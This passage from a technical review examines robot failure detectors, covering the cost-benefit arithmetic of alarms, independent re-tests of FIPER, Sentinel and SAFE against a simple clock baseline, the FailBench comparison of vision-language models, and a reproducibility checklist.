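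Li and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on earlier GR00T rollouts to predict which rollouts would fail. The classifiers made their predictions a quarter of the way to the time limit, for rollouts still running. The first classifier received only the task and the elapsed time. The second also received joint and hand positions, gripper width and recent actions. The third received all of this plus an image novelty score, the average distance between the current image's embedding and those of the five most similar images from successful rollouts. The researchers fixed the classifiers before collecting new data and decided that a useful image score should raise AUROC by at least 0.02.

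The first test had 416 rollouts of four tasks. AUROC was 0.500 for task and time, 0.715 with robot state and actions, and 0.726 with image novelty. But one task, involving an eggplant, had only four successful rollouts still running, below the researchers' minimum of five. They treated the planned comparison as inconclusive and did not add rollouts or drop the task to make it conclusive.

A second test used 1,248 new rollouts of two tasks, one with a carrot and one with a spoon. Image novelty raised the average AUROC from 0.7717 to 0.7752, a gain of 0.0035 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.0007 to 0.0062. That is about 35 more correctly ordered pairs for every 10,000 pairs of one failed and one successful rollout, compared with a target of 200. The gain came entirely from the spoon task, where AUROC rose by 0.0082, while it fell by 0.0013 on the carrot task.

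The result is a strong reason not to credit a camera-based score with everything it predicts, but it is weaker evidence about how much camera images can add in general. The policy uses camera images to choose its actions, so the classifier that received only state and actions already had some visual information indirectly. The image score was also a single number from a general-purpose image network. A detector that recognizes a missing mug might add much more, particularly for mistakes that leave the arm's movements unchanged, such as picking up the wrong object.

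A learned motion model also added little in an earlier test with another policy, Octo. Five networks predicted the movement of the joints and hand, much like PEDM. Adding their prediction errors to task, time and movement data raised AUROC by 0.0099 on 640 rollouts, about half the 0.02 target. The networks did almost no better than a simple linear model trained on the same data.

### Whether an alarm comes in time to help

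Even a detector that adds information is useful only if someone can do something about the failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this by returning a simulator to saved moments of a rollout and letting the policy continue from each one several times with small random disturbances. They also tried a scripted recovery in which the arm pauses, lowers and opens the gripper if it was closed, and backs away before the policy resumes. They ran 128,340 of these continuations in total, using OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

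A moment counted as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there was at least 50 percent. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failed rollouts on LIBERO-Plus, only 14 contained a recoverable moment if the policy continued. Adding the scripted recovery as a second option raised the number to 34. With only these two responses, even the earliest alarm would not have given the other 32 rollouts an estimated 50 percent chance of success.

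The chance to recover also ended early. In recoverable failures, the median last step at which recovery was possible was 44 of 220 if the policy continued and 64 with the scripted recovery. The monitor that detects a motionless hand raised its alarms in failed rollouts at step 133 on average. These short windows partly explain the late alarms, since an alarm at a random step would also come too late in about 73 percent of the recoverable failures.

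The recovery script did not always improve on letting the policy continue. With a deliberately weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, 50 of 51 failures had a moment from which the robot could recover if the policy continued, but only 43 had one if the robot used the script.

### Whether acting on alarms pays

An operator can also respond to an alarm by stopping the robot, resetting the scene and starting again. A failed rollout needs a reset whether the monitor or the time limit ends it, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining time. After a false alarm, the operator has to reset the scene and restart a task that was going well.

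Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the false-alarm rate at which the savings and costs balance:

break-even rate = p/(1 − p) × d × saving per correct alarm / cost per false alarm

Here p is the share of rollouts that fail and d is the share of failures with an alarm. The researchers measure savings and losses in resets and assume that a typical successful rollout is equivalent to a tenth of a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm from the motionless-hand monitor saves 87 steps on average, or 0.09 resets. An average false alarm adds the equivalent of 1.24 resets: one for the reset itself and 0.30 for completing the task again, minus 0.06 for the time the stopped rollout would still have taken. It therefore takes about 14 correct alarms to offset one false alarm.

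| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures with an alarm | 88% | 52% |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.0% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.0% |
| Break-even rate for a detector that catches every failure at once | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |

In 1,000 rollouts with OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor's correct alarms would save about 11 resets, and its false alarms would add about 78. The researchers set its threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which would be too high even for the ideal detector in the last row.

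Monitors can score well on standard measures without clearly reducing the number of resets per completed task. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested 15 combinations of a monitor and a test set on five measures of detection and timing. The monitors clearly beat the reference value in 61 of the 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 combinations clearly required fewer resets per completed task than never intervening. With OpenVLA-OFT, a timer that stopped the robot at step 168 required only 0.004 more resets per completed task than never intervening, while the motionless-hand monitor required 0.084 more.

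Monitors are more likely to help when failures are common. In three of six evaluations with weakened policies, a probe modeled on SAFE lowered the cost. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, in an evaluation where 34 percent of rollouts failed. Responding with the scripted recovery instead of a reset also made the monitors' extra cost 3 to 13 times smaller, but they still showed no clear benefit for the full-strength policies.

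These conclusions depend heavily on how much harm a failure does. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, and nothing broke. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and each correct alarm came early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate for the OpenVLA-OFT monitor would rise from 1 to about 11 percent. The monitor would then be worth using at its actual rate of 7.25 percent. Operators can put their own losses into the formula and take the other quantities from ordinary records of rollouts and alarms.

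The response can also fail after a correct alarm. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a system in which a general-purpose model, Astra, supervises a separate robot policy and gives it new instructions when something seems wrong. Supervision rescued about 55 percent of the rollouts in which the policy alone did steps in the wrong order or acted inconsistently, but only 30 percent of those in which it chose the wrong target. Astra intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that the robot failed both with and without supervision. It also intervened in all 11 scenes that the policy completed alone but failed under supervision. In one of these, apparently after a false alarm, it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

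## Independent re-testing of published detectors and shared code

Most published results for failure detectors come from the people who built them. They pick the tasks, write the scoring code and decide which settings to report, and even a careful team can make choices that favor its own method. Outsiders can check those choices only if they have the rollouts and the code. Xu and colleagues released code for FAIL-Detect but no rollouts, so Li and colleagues could not include it when they re-analyzed the public data from FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE.

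### Benefits and risks of shared code

Shared code reduces the risk that two teams get different results for the same detector because they programmed it differently. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues built their failure detection tests on FIPER's public framework and gave every detector the same rollouts and the same threshold rule, which makes their comparison of VFD with ACE and STAC fairer. The comparison is not an independent test of FIPER, though, because the FIPER paper has the same first and last authors.

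Even with shared code, these papers use "ACE" for two different scores. The original sets the width of its position cells from successful rollouts. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues instead set the width from the range of the current samples, because this worked better in their experiments. Under the new rule, ten samples spread over 9 mm could get the same entropy as ten spread over 9 cm. ACE's balanced accuracy on PushT was 0.71 in the first paper and 0.55 in the second. The policy and test conditions also differed, so these figures don't show how much the change in cell width affected accuracy.

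Shared code can also spread mistakes to the papers that reuse it. Li and colleagues found that, for FIPER's block-stacking task, the code calculates time-weighted accuracy with a maximum length of 120 steps, although the longest test rollout has only 100. An alarm at step 80 therefore scores 0.33 instead of 0.19, while an alarm at step 20 scores 0.83 instead of 0.80, so the error inflates scores most for slow detectors.

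### Re-running FIPER

Li and colleagues ran FIPER's official code on its released rollouts for all five tasks, using five random seeds. They counted a result as reproduced if it was within 0.05 of the published figure. FIPER's results were reproduced on all five tasks, for both balanced and time-weighted accuracy. Results for ACE, RND-OE and logpZO were also reproduced on all five, but those for a version of random network distillation that scores actions were reproduced on only one. Problems with a comparison method are easy to overlook because developers put most of their effort into their own detector, and a comparison method that scores too low makes the new detector look better than it is.

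The tolerance of 0.05 is larger than FIPER's average lead of 0.04 over ACE alone, so the re-run confirms roughly how well the detectors did, but not their exact ranking. It also used the original rollouts, so it doesn't test whether FIPER would work on another robot.

### Settings chosen on test data

Li and colleagues confirmed in the code that FIPER's developers chose its window lengths and threshold type based on average time-weighted accuracy on the test rollouts.

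Choosing the best-scoring setting raises the reported score even if every setting is equally good. Suppose ten settings all have a true balanced accuracy of 0.70, and a tester tries each one on its own 20 rollouts, half of them failures. By luck, the best of the ten will score about 0.85 on average. With 400 rollouts per setting, it will score about 0.74. In practice all settings run on the same rollouts, so their results are similar and the effect is smaller.

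To measure the effect for FIPER, Li and colleagues split the test rollouts in half, chose the setting on one half and scored it on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.040 on average, while balanced accuracy hardly changed. About three-quarters of the drop came from the rope-folding task, which has only 20 test rollouts. On the other four tasks, the average drop was about 0.01, so the choice of settings explains little of FIPER's performance there.

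### FIPER compared with a clock

The clock baseline was a more serious challenge. Li and colleagues tested it with FIPER's own calibration, alarm rule and choice of settings. The last column of the table includes only rollouts that were still running at a quarter of the maximum length, on which a clock can score no better than 0.5.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER / clock | Time-weighted accuracy, FIPER / clock | FIPER's balanced accuracy at one quarter |
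|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks | 0.661 / 0.726 | 0.542 / 0.511 | 0.547 |
| Stack blocks | 0.732 / 0.500 | 0.617 / 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 / 0.971 | 0.554 / 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Fold a rope | 0.850 / 0.850 | 0.676 / 0.498 | 0.669 |
| Push a chair | 0.969 / 1.000 | 0.836 / 0.833 | too few successes |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks, but its lead was statistically significant only on sorting and PushT. The clock's time-weighted accuracy was never significantly higher than FIPER's, and it was clearly lower on stacking and rope folding. FIPER therefore often raises alarms early enough to gain time-weighted accuracy that this clock can't.

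On PushT, FIPER and the clock both caught nearly all failures (98 and 100 percent), but FIPER raised false alarms in 56 percent of successes and the clock in only 6 percent. At a 5 percent false-alarm setting, only about a fifth of FIPER's correct alarms on PushT came after the point by which 95 percent of the successful calibration rollouts had ended, so the PushT result does not mean that FIPER merely waits for most successful rollouts to end. In the chair task, 70 percent came after that point, but that task has only ten failures.

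The clock's failure on stacking also depended on its settings. The chosen setting made it wait longer than any test rollout lasted, so it never raised an alarm. With a simpler rule, which raises an alarm once a rollout outlasts 95 percent of the successful calibration rollouts, the clock caught 99 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 3.5 percent of successful rollouts. A clock set to the best possible step for the test rollouts would also score slightly above FIPER on time-weighted accuracy, with 0.646 on stacking and 0.570 on PushT, though nobody could know that step in advance.

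### Sentinel's recordings

For Sentinel, Li and colleagues rewrote the alarm rule from the released code and reproduced every stored rollout count. They then compared the released scores with a clock on ten sets of simulated PushT rollouts and on the real chair task. The clock's balanced accuracy was between 0.89 and 1.00. No version of STAC and no vision-language model was clearly better than the clock in any set. STAC scored between 0.49 and 0.63 on PushT at a quarter of the maximum rollout length.

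The clock does so well because failed attempts last longer than successful ones, as the chair task shows. Successful attempts at that task ended between steps 12 and 24, and failed ones between steps 40 and 84. The clock raised its alarm at step 24, which caught all ten failures but caused two false alarms. GPT-4o caught nine failures with no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy was 0.95 against the clock's 0.90, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance.

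Even the comparison of timing depended on how often each method could raise an alarm. The clock's time-weighted accuracy was 0.757, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.745, but it fell to 0.643 when the clock could raise an alarm only at the moments when GPT-4o received new images.

Public recordings also let outsiders run tests that the builders did not plan. Li and colleagues scored the novelty of images from the 20 chair attempts, using only the early part that all attempts shared. AUROC was 0.94 with the original images. Covering a quarter of each image with a black square raised the novelty scores but lowered AUROC to 0.33, so successes tended to score higher than failures. The sample is small, but the result suggests that image scores may be unreliable when a camera is dirty or partly blocked.

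### SAFE's recordings

Li and colleagues tested simpler scores from the same releases, such as how improbable each chosen action token was under the policy, rather than re-running SAFE's trained probes. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, the highest improbability in a rollout predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.88. When they cut every rollout to the length of the shortest one in its task, as SAFE does, AUROC fell to 0.63. Much of the original figure therefore came from failed rollouts being longer, which supports cutting rollouts as SAFE does.

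Even after this cut, a clock scored 0.59 on the ten pooled tasks. A predictor using only each task's failure rate in other rollouts reached 0.84, higher than the token score. A probe tested on pooled tasks could therefore do well just by recognizing hard tasks.

On the two real robots in SAFE's data, the token scores performed close to chance, with AUROC from 0.45 to 0.54 on a WidowX arm and from 0.42 to 0.55 on a Franka arm. These results do not measure how well SAFE's trained probes would do in a new test.

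### FailBench

The re-analyses of FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE reuse recordings from each detector's developers. *FailBench*, by Navasardyan and colleagues, instead tests detectors on recordings from many sources. It contains 2,197 attempts, including 1,176 failures, from 12 real-world and two simulated collections. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged or edited afterward. All 13 detectors use the instruction and images from a finished attempt to classify it as a success or failure, so the benchmark does not test early warnings.

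Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 0.77. Gemma-4-31B-it reached 0.75 and GPT-4o 0.69. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored lower than these three general-purpose models. Navasardyan and colleagues also tested the models that the five detectors were built from, using the same prompts and inputs.

| Specialist | Balanced accuracy | Its base model |
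|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Guardian and FailSense score about the same as their base models, so only three specialists are clearly worse than theirs. But Guardian matches its base model only when two test sets from its own developers are included. On the other 11 sets that allow a comparison, Guardian scored 0.596 and its base model scored 0.639. Specialized training seems to have made Guardian better at detecting the kinds of failures in its own data but somewhat worse elsewhere.

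The researchers also checked whether their test setup had put the specialists at a disadvantage. Guardian's results on its builders' two sets were close to the published ones (0.74 versus 0.77, and 0.85 on both occasions). RoboFAC's 0.53 on its own data looked much worse than its published accuracy of 80.6 percent. However, 960 of the 1,204 attempts in the published test were failures, so a program that always answers "failure" would be right 79.7 percent of the time. In FailBench, RoboFAC gave that answer for all 30 failures and for 28 of 30 successes. If it did the same on the published test, its accuracy would be

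(960 × 30/30 + 244 × 2/30)/1,204 = 0.811

which is almost exactly the published figure. The model's behavior had not changed. Plain accuracy had hidden the fact that it could barely recognize a success.

All 13 detectors performed poorly when the outcome depended on contact. None exceeded 0.60 on recordings of parts being assembled, such as a peg going into a hole. In another recording, a gripper failed to close around some grapes. The grapes seemed to be in its grasp from one camera, but two other views showed them still on the table. The model classified the attempt as a success. A half-shut gripper above a mug could cause the same error.

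The detector's balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797, when Gemini 3 Flash first chose the relevant part of the image and then judged only a closer view of it. This corrected 223 judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong.

### How much weight the audits can bear

Li and colleagues fixed the plans for their original re-analyses before reading the results, but they still call this work exploratory. They designed several later checks after seeing earlier results and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some apparent differences may be due to chance. They also changed how the clock handles ties after rounding errors had caused it to raise false alarms. This change did not affect the results of any trained detector.

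Many of the error margins are also too narrow because they were calculated as if the alarm threshold were fixed, when another set of calibration rollouts would have given a different threshold. When Li and colleagues accounted for this in STAC, the typical 95 percent confidence interval for balanced accuracy widened from 0.19 to 0.27. The two chair data sets, from FIPER and Sentinel, may contain the same 20 attempts, so results on them should not count as two independent findings.

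The researchers also tested their own advice on the sorting task. They chose detectors by accuracy at a quarter of the maximum length instead of over full rollouts, which improved balanced accuracy on held-out rollouts by 0.045. SAFE's simpler method of cutting every rollout to the shortest length led to the same choices, so the researchers' method had no advantage over it on this task.

FailBench is also limited to tabletop robot arms with two-finger grippers, and the detectors don't receive the force or sound recordings that four of its sources contain. The best model tested on it dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

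Each audit also comes from a single group, so other researchers should check the audits too. The best-supported findings are those anyone can verify with simple arithmetic, such as the effect of rollout length on balanced accuracy and the effect of RoboFAC's unbalanced test. The exact ranking of detectors is much less certain.

### A checklist for builders and testers

A team that releases a detector should:

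- Publish every rollout at full length, including the calibration rollouts and failures, and state why each one ended.
- Publish the score at every step. FIPER's exported results contain only the time of the first alarm, which is not enough to compute AUROC, and four of Sentinel's 17 data sets have no detector scores.
- List the rollouts used to choose settings, and keep them out of the final test.
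- Record the code version, the random seeds and every change to a comparison method.
- Have a second person check a sample of the labels. In SAFE's Franka data, the recorded outcome contradicts the file name in 12 of 1,464 rollouts. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of FailBench by hand and replaced unclear or wrongly labeled attempts.

A team that re-tests it should:

- Post its plan on a public site that records the date before collecting any data. Li and colleagues wrote the plan for their largest new test beforehand but uploaded it only after the test had begun, so the public date can't prove the order.
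- Reproduce the published figures with the original code and rollouts, using a tolerance chosen in advance.
- Write the alarm rule again from the paper's description and compare the alarms one by one, since running the same code twice repeats its mistakes.
- Include a clock and a detector that always predicts failure.
- Choose all settings on separate rollouts, then test on a new robot or policy.
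- Send the results to the original builders and publish their reply.

### Shared robots for testing

Few groups have enough robots to test a detector on several kinds of hardware. Shared facilities could help, although most test policies rather than detectors.

*RoboArena* (2025) proposes that many laboratories evaluate policies in their own surroundings instead of copying one standard setup. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, evaluators at seven institutions compared seven policies in pairs over 600 attempts, without knowing which policy was which. RoboArena has made evaluation data public, including a collection dated early 2026, and FailBench could choose from 10,783 of the project's recordings. Such recordings are enough to test a vision-language model, but ACE needs repeated action samples and SAFE needs embeddings. Someone would have to save these during the attempt or obtain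 them later by running the policy again on the recorded images.

The evaluation service armnet lets anyone submit a compatible policy for 20 attempts on a real two-armed robot. The task is to press a green button with the left arm and a yellow one with the right. The buttons spring back and an instrumented box records success, so nobody has to reset the scene or judge the result. This setup would suit repeated fault tests, but 20 attempts are too few to measure a detector well. If ten attempts failed and the detector caught eight, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 49 to 94 percent.

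RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks, 18 real ones, and a public leaderboard that lists 30 policies. A policy needs to be connected to RoboDojo's shared code only once to run in both settings. Testers could use a similar connection to run one detector on many policies, but a timing error in the connecting code would affect every result.

RoboColosseum, a project with the AI platform Hugging Face, offers access to more than 100 robots in 140 environments, according to *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026). The partners plan to provide 10,000 hours of evaluation and publish every rollout, including the failures. If each rollout and reset took two minutes, that would produce 300,000 recordings. At a rate of one stuck gripper motor per 10,000 rollouts, about 30 recordings would contain this fault without anyone having injected it, though someone would still have to find and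 label them.
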